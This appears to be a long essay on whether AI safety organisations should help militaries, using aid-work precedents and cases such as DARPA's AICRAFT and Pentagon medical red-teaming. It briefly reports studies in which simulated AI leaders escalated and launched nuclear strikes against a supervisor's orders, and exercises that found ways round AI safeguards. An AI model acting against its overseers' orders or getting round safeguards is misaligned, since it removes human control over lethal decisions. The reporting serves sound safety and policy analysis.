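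Cross-country evidence does not settle whether military forces make aid work more dangerous. Hoelscher, Miklian and Nygård (2017), in *Conflict, Peacekeeping and Humanitarian Security*, used global data for 1997 to 2014 and found that an international military force seemed neither to raise nor to lower the danger to aid workers. Attacks were more common where there was armed conflict and where it was more severe. But because they analysed whole countries, they could have missed added danger around particular bases. Zhang and Dorussen (2025), in *Does peacekeeping mitigate the impact of aid on conflict?*, describe the effect of peacekeepers on aid workers' security as contested, and cite work suggesting that attacks near peacekeepers mostly reflect peacekeepers and aid workers going to the same places.

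Insurgents may also attack aid workers because of what their work achieves, rather than out of confusion. Narang and Stanton (2017), in *A strategic logic of attacking aid workers*, examined attacks in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2012 and found that insurgents targeted aid workers where their services probably strengthened support for the government. On this view, an effective clinic threatens insurgents even if its doctors are neutral, because it helps the government. A Taliban fighter quoted by KAXE (2017), an American radio station, gave a reason along these lines, distinguishing organisations that came to help the poor from those that came to promote Western democracy. Motives could also be much cruder. Abby Stoddard, who studies violence against aid workers, described commanders who, instead of paying young fighters, let them attack aid workers.

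Neutrality still seems to have protected some aid workers. According to UNHCR's *Afghanistan*, insurgents abducted 59 aid agency staff in 2009, and the NGO Safety Office found that the captors released most of them unharmed after checking that they were neutral and accepted by local people.

One older finding may be more useful to AI researchers than the regressions. In 2004, McHugh and Gostelow of Save the Children compared the different kinds of work that reconstruction teams did. Aid workers seemed safer where the teams concentrated on security and extending the government's authority than where they handed out relief. The researchers admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, and Mitchell's data could not test the finding because Mitchell recorded only whether a province had a team. If the finding is right, the danger came from soldiers doing the aid agencies' job, and their presence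 in the province did little harm by itself.

### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound. The nurses gave real vaccine. But after the first doses in a poor part of town, Afridi's team moved on to bin Laden's neighbourhood instead of returning with the follow-up doses. The drive seems to have produced no usable DNA. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and the *Guardian* exposed the scheme in July.

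The Taliban then used the story in a campaign against vaccines and the people who gave them. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how many children missed their vaccinations as a result. They used a method called difference-in-differences, because a simple comparison of vaccination rates before and after July 2011 would also include the effects of everything else that changed in Pakistan that year. They compared children due their vaccines before the news with children due theirs afterwards. They then tested whether the gap between the two groups was larger in districts where Islamist parties had more support, and where people were presumably more willing to believe the Taliban.

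In districts at the 90th percentile of support for Islamist parties, vaccination fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. An earlier version of *In Vaccines We Trust?* reported the result as a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation increase in support. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021). One possible reason is an old rumour in Pakistan that vaccines are a plot to sterilise Muslims.

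These figures measure how much more vaccination fell where Islamist parties were strong than where they were weak, not the fall in Pakistan as a whole. Suppose the news cut vaccination by five percentage points where the parties were weak and by 20 where they were strong. The estimate would be 15 points, which leaves out the five points that every district lost. In that respect the estimate may be too low. It also combines the effect of the ruse with the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it, and nobody can separate the two, because the propaganda relied on a true story. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) similarly write, in a summary for general readers, that groups that want to spread mistrust can magnify doubts about vaccines.

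Organisations with no proven part in the scheme also suffered for it. Pakistani investigators alleged that Save the Children had put Afridi in touch with the CIA. The charity denied this, but in September 2012 the government ordered the charity's foreign staff to leave the country. That December, gunmen killed several polio vaccinators within a few days, and the UN temporarily suspended its part in the campaign. Militants had other grievances against vaccinators, including anger over American drone strikes, so it is hard to say how many of the attacks the scheme caused.

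American officials defended the operation at first, arguing that the vaccinations were genuine and that the public would have expected the CIA to try every means of finding bin Laden. Leon Panetta, who had run the agency at the time, said in early 2012 that Afridi had been helpful and had done nothing treasonous to Pakistan. In January 2013 the deans of a dozen American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest. Lisa Monaco, his adviser on counterterrorism, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 not to make operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers, and not to exploit genetic material obtained through them. The promise came three years after the operation was exposed and did not mention other kinds of medical or relief work.

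### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

In Gaza, aid was openly connected to one side in the war. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation with American and Israeli backing, began distributing food in May 2025, after an 11-week Israeli blockade. It "effectively supplanted" the UN (EWN, *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation announces end of its mission*, 2025), because Israel had tightly restricted the established agencies. American contractors guarded its fenced sites, and Israeli troops controlled the land around them. The foundation had four main sites, whereas the UN and its partners had previously used about 400 distribution points. The US State Department approved $30 million for the foundation in June, but the foundation did not name its other large donors.

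UN agencies refused to take part. Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, told the Security Council that May that the plan would limit aid to part of Gaza, force people to move again and make food depend on political and military aims. The foundation's first director, Jake Wood, a former US Marine, resigned the day before it started work. He had concluded that the foundation could not carry out the plan while keeping to humanitarian principles.

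The backers' main argument was that UN deliveries let Hamas steal food. UN officials replied that they had seen no evidence of large-scale theft and had supplies ready to bring in if Israel would let them. The two positions led to very different systems. Guarding a few large sites makes sense if theft is the main problem, but hungry people then have to walk long distances through a war zone to reach them.

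By the end of July 2025, the UN human rights office had counted 1,373 people killed while looking for food since late May, 859 of them near the foundation's sites and 514 along the routes of food convoys. It attributed most of the killings to the Israeli military. MSF's *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation Food Distribution Violence Leaves Survivors with Enduring Consequences* cites the same office for more than 2,140 deaths by September and links them all to the foundation, though that total may include deaths along convoy routes. Between June and October, MSF's own staff at two clinics in Khan Younis recorded at least 32 deaths and treated 1,885 people injured in the violence at the sites.

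The foundation called the UN's figures false and misleading, and said that the deadliest incidents involved UN convoys. The human rights office did find that people were dying around convoys, but by its figures more than three in five of the deaths up to July happened near the foundation's sites. The Israeli military acknowledged that its troops had fired warning shots at people approaching them and that civilians had been harmed, and it issued new instructions. A security contractor also publicly described "barbaric" tactics at the sites, according to PBS.

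The foundation stopped work when a ceasefire began on 10 October and closed for good on 24 November. Its director, John Acree, said it had shown "there's a better way to deliver aid to Gazans". According to News On AIR's *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation Winds Down Operations* (2025), he also credited it with preventing looting and contributing to the ceasefire. The foundation put its total at 187 million meals, which Dawn (2025) calculated was less than one a day for each of Gaza's two million people. The State Department thanked it for sharing valuable lessons, while Hamas wanted it prosecuted. The Intercept (2025) reported that UG Solutions, the contractor that had guarded the sites, planned to stay in the region and had hired lobbyists with ties to President Trump.

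The other agencies refused to join but were still subject to Israel's control. In December 2025 Israel announced that it would suspend more than two dozen aid organisations, including MSF, for failing to meet its new vetting rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel says it will halt operations of several humanitarian organizations in Gaza* (2025).

### Covert use of a safety organisation

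The closest equivalent to the Pakistani case would be an intelligence service using safety testing to spy. For example, it might recruit an employee of a nonprofit evaluator to copy technical details while testing a Chinese company's model, or hide data collection in a free testing tool. The evaluator's managers might know nothing about it. If the story came out, foreign companies would have good reason to turn away that evaluator and probably every other one from the same country, as Save the Children's experience suggests. Companies that never wanted outside testing would be especially keen to repeat the story, much as the Taliban were.

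In other respects the comparison is weak. Parents in rural Pakistan could not check what was in a syringe, but an AI company can read a testing tool's code and run it on an offline computer. A Chinese developer probably already assumes that an American evaluator may have contacts in American intelligence, so there is less trust to destroy than there was between families and vaccinators. And when a company refuses a test, a dangerous fault may go undetected. That harm comes later than a missed vaccination and is harder to see, because it would not show up in any survey.

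A safety organisation could ask a government for a promise like the one in Monaco's letter, covering its staff, tools and meetings with foreign colleagues. It should ask before anything has gone wrong.

### Resemblance to the military

Safety organisations and defence bodies can come to look alike without any deception. A defence body may call its own weapons testing "AI safety", hire former evaluators and use the same published tests. A minister may praise independent researchers as part of the national team, as Powell did with aid organisations. MSF's *Military Humanitarianism* blames most aid organisations in Afghanistan, as well as the coalition, for the confusion there. Researchers could contribute to similar confusion in their own field by describing a defence contract in the same terms as their public work.

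Researchers seldom face physical attack, so a mistaken belief about who they work for harms them much less than it harms aid workers, and they have time to correct it. An evaluator can publish its contract and list of funders, while an aid worker at a roadblock may have only a few seconds to explain. Even in Afghanistan, it is uncertain whether resembling the military led to attacks on aid workers, so it would be rash to treat that case as proof that any visible contact with a military will ruin a research group.

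Narang and Stanton's explanation is more troubling for AI safety, because making identities clearer would not help. A researcher in Beijing may understand that an American evaluator is a private charity with honest methods. But if the evaluator's tests make American targeting systems more reliable, the researcher still has a reason to stop sharing results with it. Separate offices and careful labels can correct a mistaken belief about who the evaluator works for, but they do little when the researcher correctly believes that its work helps the American military.

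### Dependence on protection or money

A safety organisation might need a defence body's money, security clearances for its staff, or access to a classified network that nobody else can provide, though it would rarely need soldiers to guard it. If the defence body can withdraw these things, researchers who expect to lose their access may soften a report even when nobody censors them. Some organisations have advised armed forces for years and stayed independent, so a contract alone does not prove dependence. Whether the organisation could keep operating without the contract matters more.

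Forced Migration Review described many aid agencies in Afghanistan as almost entirely dependent on American funding, and said it was no wonder that ordinary Afghans were confused about whose side the agencies were on. In Gaza, even agencies that took nothing from Israel needed its permission to work. Access to a classified AI system is more like the Gaza case, because a nonprofit that took no defence money would still need the defence ministry's consent to test the ministry's model.

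AI evaluators have less excuse than the aid agencies in Gaza had for accepting terms that compromise them. People in Gaza needed food every day, which gave the agencies a strong reason to accept bad terms. An evaluator can turn down a defence contract without depriving anyone of food, and it can go on testing public models. The military model may still go into service with a fault that the evaluator would have found. The evaluator has to weigh that risk, but it usually has time to negotiate.

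The UN refused to take part in the Gaza aid scheme, but the scheme went ahead with contractors who had fewer objections. The same may happen when a safety organisation refuses to work with a defence ministry. But the agencies that stayed out were still acceptable afterwards. According to Dawn, the ceasefire plan barred institutions associated "in any manner" with Israel or Hamas from distributing aid.

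## Deciding whether to help a defence body at all

If a safety organisation refuses a defence ministry's offer, it may protect only its own standing, as the aid agencies did in Gaza. The organisation has to ask whether refusing would achieve more than that, and whether helping would.

### The case for helping

Armed forces are adopting AI whether or not safety researchers help them. In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 fighter under human supervision, in tests meant to speed up the development of combat AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, from nine countries, and 14 of them were in use by 2024. Armed forces also have willing suppliers. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in 2024, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, notes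 that OpenAI and Anthropic each later won a $200 million Pentagon contract.

If safety researchers stay away, people who know less about AI will write the rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that defence officials led the early efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, with little technical advice. One influential definition covered only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Rules based on that definition would have applied to almost no weapon in use.

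Armed forces also have their own reasons to want reliable AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, researchers saw models launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models are now old and the wars were simulated, but militaries and safety researchers both want to avoid systems that might do this.

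### The case against

Commanders will use a reliable weapon more often, and in more places, than an unreliable one. AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research and offers it to the US government, argues that alignment is likely to last as models improve only if it also makes them more capable. If that is right, any lasting alignment work given to a defence body will also make its models more capable.

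A reliable system is also not necessarily a restrained one. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov went against procedure by calling it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have passed the warning on, and Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could leave room for disobedience like Petrov's.

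A respected evaluator also gives credibility to the system it tests, because a ministry can announce that independent experts tested it without revealing what they found. The AI Now Institute points out that corporate secrecy shields the developers of military AI and classification shields its use. When people can see little of the tests, they have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the more technical criticism that AI companies and AI safety organisations are weakening the standards that weapons and nuclear plants already have to meet. Engineers in those fields start from a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.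 He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Once the threshold is set, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case", often without setting a threshold. Khlaaf and West cite frameworks in which a developer commits to showing that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but which give no number and do not define a catastrophe. The strictest level on a standard engineering scale allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. An evaluator would need about 30,000 representative trials without a single failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone. A red team that tried 500 hostile prompts and found nothing could claim a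 failure rate below about 0.6%, and only if the prompts resembled real use.

Khlaaf and West fear that an officer responsible for a risk will see familiar terms and approve a system that nobody has tested to the standard those terms usually imply. They also object when developers offer general benchmarks, such as scores on puzzles, as evidence about models meant for targeting. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. In one case they cite, an Israeli algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but ignored phones that were switched off and children who had none. An ordinary hazard analysis would probably have caught this.

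Their criticism of the vocabulary is convincing, but it isn't a case against all help. They want the Pentagon to keep its established testing methods, and somebody has to apply those methods to AI. A safety organisation could accept everything they say about thresholds and still test one system for one use, against a limit set by a public authority, without calling anything "safe" in general. They are less convincing when they treat tests of a model's intentions as speculation. A model that launches a strike against orders is a hazard, and an engineer who checked only for faulty components could miss it. They propose public deliberation about acceptable risk, which they say may take years or decades. The AI Now Institute, where they both work, sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until there is rigorous evidence that it can be made safe enough.

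### Working on arms control and regulation instead

A researcher who finds both cases persuasive could stay out of weapons programmes and work on limiting them. Fujimoto and Benz propose several such projects, including one to find out whether the computing power used to train a military model predicts how dangerous it is. They suspect the link is stronger for military systems than for AI in general. If so, governments could agree to limit computing power and monitor it, much as they have monitored nuclear material. A more modest step is a confidence-building measure, in which rivals tell each other about their programmes without agreeing to limits.

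Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulators to judge weapons by how they behave. They would require extra oversight for any system that needs modern AI to function, and so carries its risks, if it contributes to decisions about lethal force, even when a human makes the final choice. This would cover planning tools that only advise a commander, which many definitions of autonomous weapons leave out.

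Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the objections. A country that opens its systems to inspection may reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons, and software is harder to inspect than a laboratory. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that these difficulties make the work more urgent. That is fair, but urgency does not make a treaty more likely.

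Arms control is the best choice for researchers who are valuable because of their foreign contacts, since they can work openly and offer the same help to every side. It does little to protect soldiers or civilians who will be near a faulty system next year. It also involves some contact with the military, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect researchers who want to shape policy to engage with armed forces. But a researcher can meet with officers or publish a verification method without working for a defence ministry.

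### Whether it happens anyway

People who justify helping a defence body by saying "it happens anyway" may mean that the body will build the system without them, which is usually true of a rich country's armed forces. They may also mean that the result will be the same without them because another organisation could easily take their place. In that case their help would change nothing, so they have no reason to give it.

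A better version of the argument is that the ministry will build the system either way, but it will be more dangerous without help. That depends on what the ministry does with a system that nobody has tested properly. If it keeps the system out of service, refusal delays deployment, which may be what the researcher wanted. If it deploys the system anyway, refusal does leave people in more danger, but such a ministry may also ignore a bad test result. Advocates of engagement often claim both that armed forces need reliability and that they will deploy unreliable systems if researchers refuse, and these claims are hard to reconcile.

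The evidence is mixed on whether defence bodies heed the known weaknesses of AI models. Khlaaf and West report that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza to help identify targets, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". A safety organisation can ask the ministry it is considering helping for examples of systems that the ministry delayed or cancelled because of test results. If there are none, the ministry may not act on the organisation's own report either.

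The argument also changes when many people use it at once. Suppose a ministry offers poor terms for a job that any of ten evaluators could do. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, so all ten might accept. But if all ten refused, the ministry would have to offer better terms or go without. Even without a coordinator, evaluators could tell each other which terms they have turned down.

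### Five questions in order

An organisation that hasn't ruled out defence work on principle can go through these questions in order and stop when an answer is bad enough.

1. What need would the help meet? The organisation should be able to name a system, a use and a failure that it might find. "Making the ministry's AI safe" is too vague to test.
2. Would a civilian or public route meet the same need? The organisation might publish a test that the ministry can run for itself, or pass the request to a state institute. As with the Oslo rule on last resort, only a route that works in time counts.
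3. Who could use the result, and for what? The list should include people other than the client, and uses that would begin only in a war. If it includes something that the organisation would refuse to do directly, and no agreement could prevent that use, it should decline.
4. Can the organisation state publicly that it is helping? It should be able to name the partner, the subject and the payment, even if some findings stay secret. Otherwise staff and colleagues may learn of the work from a leak, and wonder what else they haven't heard about.
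5. Would refusal change anything? This question comes last because people who ask it first tend to excuse themselves from the others. A chemist could use it to justify improving a nerve agent, on the grounds that another chemist was available.

### An invented calculation

For offers that survive the questions, a rough calculation can show where the disagreement lies:

Net value = (chance that your advice is adopted − chance that equal advice comes from elsewhere) × harm avoided − harm from lending legitimacy − value of trust lost

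Suppose a nonprofit is deciding whether to red-team a ministry's model for summarising intelligence (all figures here are invented). It assigns a value of 100 to the harm that good advice would prevent, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the ministry would adopt its advice. If it refused, it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else would give equally good advice, which the ministry would be just as likely to adopt. The chance of adoption would then be 20%, so helping raises it by 20 percentage points. On the same scale, the nonprofit puts the harm from lending legitimacy at 8 and the loss of trust at 6. The net value of helping is 0.20 × 100 − 8 − 6 = 6, so the nonprofit should help, though only just.

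| Input | Estimate | The answer turns negative if it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ministry adopts the nonprofit's advice | 40% | falls below 34% |
| Chance that it gets and adopts equal advice elsewhere | 20% | rises above 26% |
| Harm avoided | 100 | falls below 70 |
| Harm from lending legitimacy | 8 | rises above 14 |
| Value of trust lost | 6 | rises above 12 |

The answer is most sensitive to the two probabilities. Changing either by slightly more than six percentage points can reverse it, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. If a second competent evaluator enters the market and the chance that the ministry would follow equal advice from someone else rises from 20% to 35%, the net value falls to −9. This chance is easily confused with the 50% chance that someone else offers equal advice, which the ministry might ignore. Entering 50% instead of 20% would give −24.

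The nonprofit has to subtract any harm that its help makes possible from "harm avoided". If a good test result would lead the ministry to use the model for choosing targets as well, the nonprofit might lower that figure from 100 to 60, which would make the net value −2. The nonprofit also bears the downsides whether or not the ministry follows its advice, because signing the contract already associates it with the ministry's work.

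The same contract can suit one organisation and not another. A university group with close Chinese collaborators might score its loss of trust at 30, for a total of −18. A state institute that already works with the defence ministry might score its loss at 1, for a total of 11.

The formula has no term for the belief that helping an army is wrong whatever the consequences. Someone who holds that belief doesn't need the calculation, and its result can't refute them.

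### AICRAFT

In early 2026 AE Studio invited alignment researchers to apply for AICRAFT, a small DARPA-funded programme. The company planned to choose six people with ideas too risky or unusual to find support elsewhere. Each would receive $1,000 and spend about four hours over two weeks directing the company's engineers, who would put in more than 60 hours. AE Studio would judge the applications and recommend the most promising projects to DARPA for another three months. The company hoped that success would lead to much larger government spending on alignment.

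One reader of the announcement, who opposed war, compared it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling. The reader thought that aligning AI with a military would make it more dangerous, and wanted models to have firm moral principles such as peace and lawful behaviour. A defender of the programme replied that it used "6.1" money, the Pentagon's category for basic research, and so paid for fundamental science, as a National Science Foundation grant does. Defenders also argued that the Pentagon would build AI regardless, with worse alignment if good researchers refused to help, and that the objector was putting moral purity ahead of consequences. But they also said that the Pentagon can't deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives, and if that is true, a shortage of alignment research would hold its systems back.

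The 6.1 label describes what the money is for. Neither the label nor civilian funding limits who may use the result. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which its operator can switch on or off for different users. The researchers published it openly in July. AE Studio now lists the method in a Pentagon marketplace as "Awardable", meaning that officials have assessed it and may buy it. Nothing suggests that the method came out of AICRAFT. So a researcher who refuses DARPA's money but publishes the work may still help the Pentagon.

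Many applicants had a civilian alternative. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a first group of grants from a fund that had reached £27 million. AE Studio itself helps to run a fellowship with a charity, the AI Alignment Foundation. According to *AIAF Fellowship 2026*, the fellowship pays $12,000 for eight weeks, covers computing costs and has every team work towards a public post. It suits someone who can take two months off, but a senior researcher with four hours to spare and an idea that nobody else will fund would have had fewer alternatives.

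AE Studio assumed that researchers have too few engineers to test all their ideas, but that shortage may be shrinking. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (August 2026), AI agents spent about six hours repeatedly improving alignment methods, and the results beat the best one-off ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Starting from the humans' ideas did not help the agents. But the agents had a measured score to improve against, and an unusual idea may not have one.

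AE Studio publicly announced the programme and its funder, so participants could have been open about them too. The terms for publishing were less clear. A reader asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the government would own the results, what would happen to data and code, and what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing. Anyone offered a place needed written answers before starting, because a final report is of limited use to other researchers if they can't see the code.

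One researcher's refusal to join AICRAFT would have changed very little. The project involved only 24 hours of expert time, four from each of six people, and DARPA has far larger plans. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), a DARPA programme manager's letter to universities, offered $750,000 to $3 million or more per project for work on interpreting, controlling and securing AI. Eight leading AI companies had helped to define the problems, and GovSignals lists the intelligence agencies' research arm among the government participants. AICRAFT probably mattered more as a precedent than for its research. Its participants would have shown that alignment researchers were willing to work with DARPA, and AE Studio already names DARPA alongside Anthropic as a collaborator in its advertising.

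On balance, a researcher had a reasonable case for joining AICRAFT if they had a written right to publish and no other outlet for their idea. A researcher who could have joined the fellowship had little reason to choose AICRAFT instead.

By early December 2026, AICRAFT appeared to have published no results or list of participants and announced no extension. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio has since announced a new government-funded programme, again with six researchers and two-week sprints. It is unclear whether this is a successor to AICRAFT. AICRAFT invited researchers to bring their own ideas, whereas applicants to the new programme must address one of six set questions.

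## Choosing what kind of help to give

A safety organisation that decides to help a defence body still has to choose how. The nonprofit in the earlier example could red-team the ministry's intelligence-summarising model, as asked. It could instead publish a guide to testing such models, or teach the ministry's staff to test them. It could work with the ministry on a danger that worries them both, such as hidden text in an intercepted document that makes the model leave things out of its summary. Or it could send a security-cleared employee to sit with the analysts who use the model.

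The table lists these options from the least to the most closely tied to military operations.

| Kind of help | What the partner gains | What the organisation can verify and publish | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public guidance open to all | Methods it can use without asking anyone | Everything it wrote, but little about who follows it | The partner ignores it, or follows the easy parts |
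| Training and advice | Better judgement about its own plans | Its general advice, but rarely the decisions that followed | Nothing changes, and the partner cites the contact as proof of its good faith |
| Testing a defined system | A list of faults, and the right to say that outsiders looked | Its methods and results, if the contract allows, but seldom the repairs | The partner announces the test and keeps the results |
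| Joint work on a shared danger | Skills or data that it lacks | Its own half of the work | Each side has to take the other's half on trust |
| Cleared staff embedded with the user | Expert help during operations | Almost nothing in public, though its staff see a great deal | The staff adopt the unit's aims |

Distance from operations mostly protects an organisation's reputation, since a weapons designer can read a public guide as easily as a hospital can.

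### Public guidance

An organisation that publishes guidance needs no contract, and it can offer the same help to every country. Governments also ask for contributions to their own guidance. According to NIST, CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a person gets from using an AI model. A nonprofit that commented could improve a test that intelligence agencies may later use, and anyone could read its proposals. In October, the US signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), announced public advice on preparing for AI incidents, to which CAISSI had contributed. So CAISSI still issues general guidance, though it has stopped publishing reviews of particular models.

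Officials can ignore guidance. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to require benchmark results before it awards a contract, and to keep them in a central repository where officials can compare models over time. If the Pentagon did this, a good public benchmark could affect what it buys. The Pentagon now relies largely on vendor-led pilot programmes, and vendors have little reason to choose tests that their products fail.

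### Training and advice

Advice can influence decisions that a public guide never would. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful AI, sits on the executive committee of a group that studies AI in nuclear command and control. The Institute for Security and Technology lists a retired deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services as co-chair of one of the group's working groups. Bourgon can argue with such people about nuclear risk without his institute testing or building anything for an air force.

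The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an American nonprofit founded in 2003 by the aid worker Marla Ruzicka, has gone further and advised commanders during wars. In Afghanistan, it pressed the NATO-led force to record the civilians it harmed, investigate each case and compensate families. The force set up a cell to track civilian casualties in 2008, and in July 2009 its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell by 47% over two years in which the war grew and insurgents killed more civilians.

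CIVIC's advice does not account for the whole fall in civilian deaths. President Karzai was protesting loudly about air strikes, and McChrystal believed that every dead civilian created new insurgents. The advice probably helped because commanders already wanted fewer civilian deaths but lacked a method for reducing them. The UN's count also mattered because it let outsiders check whether the new rules were working without relying on figures from NATO or CIVIC.

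Critics of this kind of work say it makes war easier to accept. Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues in *Humane* (2021) that Americans who worked to make their country's wars less brutal also helped make them endless, because the public stopped asking whether to fight them. Someone who advises an army on reliable AI could face the same criticism. The drop of 388 deaths from 2008 to 2010 is a strong reply, but it does not show that Moyn is wrong about the longer run.

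Unlike most advisers, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers armed forces secrecy. Its delegates visit prisoners, report what they find to the detaining authorities, and normally tell nobody else. Commanders let the delegates in partly for that reason. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this reasoning in 1999, when it ruled that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had seen.

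The ICRC worked under this arrangement in Iraq, where it made 29 visits to 14 coalition detention sites between March and November 2003. At Abu Ghraib in October, delegates found men kept naked in dark, empty cells. They interrupted the visit to demand an explanation, and a military intelligence officer told them that this was "part of the process". In the weeks after that visit, American guards took many of the photographs that later became notorious. The ICRC gave the coalition a full written report in February 2004, but the public learned of it only in May, when the *Wall Street Journal* published a leaked copy. The ICRC objected to the leak and said that its private requests had led to some corrective action, but critics replied that the worst abuse had continued anyway.

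The ICRC usually keeps its findings confidential, but it has published the conditions under which it may speak out. The violations must be major and repeated, its delegates must have seen them or reliable sources confirmed them, private approaches must have failed, and publicity must help the victims. It spoke out about Myanmar in 2007. An AI evaluator could publish similar conditions before it gives any confidential advice, so that its silence would not look like approval. It would be in a weaker position than the ICRC, though. The Geneva Conventions give ICRC delegates a right to visit prisoners of war, but no treaty gives an evaluator a right to see a military model, so an evaluator that spoke out once might never be given access again.

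### Testing a defined system

In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI systems, ran a red-teaming exercise for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Participants tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. According to CDAO (2025), more than 200 people took part and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

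The Pentagon invited volunteers from the military health system to take part in the exercise, which it described as "crowdsourced". They included clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. Unlike members of the public, they knew what a dangerous clinical summary looks like. They worked anonymously, and the cases were fictional, so no patient's records were at risk.

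Very little about the study's findings became public. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said some of the biases were "related to demographics" but would not share much more. When asked which models were tested, the spokesperson said the study had masked their identities to prevent bias. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers during an exercise, but it doesn't justify withholding them from patients or rival buyers afterwards.

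The published figures also don't show how bad the models were. The 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, but without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the models failed once in five tries or once in five hundred. The findings might be 800 separate faults or 50 faults that many people noticed. By contrast, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, describes a smaller civilian exercise in which 80 participants used 376 different prompts and six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers. Readers can therefore compare the number of failures with the number of prompts.

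The Pentagon promised to use the findings in benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, in a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises, and in policy. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that Seileen Mullen, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, expected the findings to play "a crucial role" in policy on medical AI. The following August, the Defense Health Agency's chief data officer gave a talk on red-teaming AI for military medicine at a research symposium, according to DVIDS's *MHSRS 2025* (2025).

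The agency then began using a similar tool. From 31 October to 11 December 2025, about 400 clinicians at four hospitals and clinics tried out software that records appointments and drafts the clinical notes. In 2026 the agency extended the software to military hospitals and clinics worldwide. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) reports faster note-taking and happier patients, and stresses that a clinician must review and sign every note. It gives no error rates and does not mention the 2024 exercise. The omission may mean little, because drafting notes from a conversation is a different task from summarising existing ones. But outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 800 findings changed the product the agency bought or how its doctors use it.

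Humane Intelligence chose medicine, which is about the least contentious subject a defence body can offer. Even so, the defence agency presents its note-taking software as part of becoming an "AI-first force", and a military doctor points out that better care means fewer days when troops are unfit to fight. Researchers who object to all military work will object to medical projects too, but most others will think it worth preventing a wrong drug dose in a soldier's record.

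A civilian partner would not have guaranteed publication either. In October 2024 Humane Intelligence ran another exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where four companies submitted AI products for attack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) names the co-organiser only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder identifies it as NIST, the civilian standards agency. It reports that the testers found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards and that the report stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report never appeared. In the same few months Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with a Singaporean government agency that covered nine countries and languages, and Singapore is building tests from the data. The same nonprofit ran each exercise, so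 the difference in what became public probably came from the partners and the terms.

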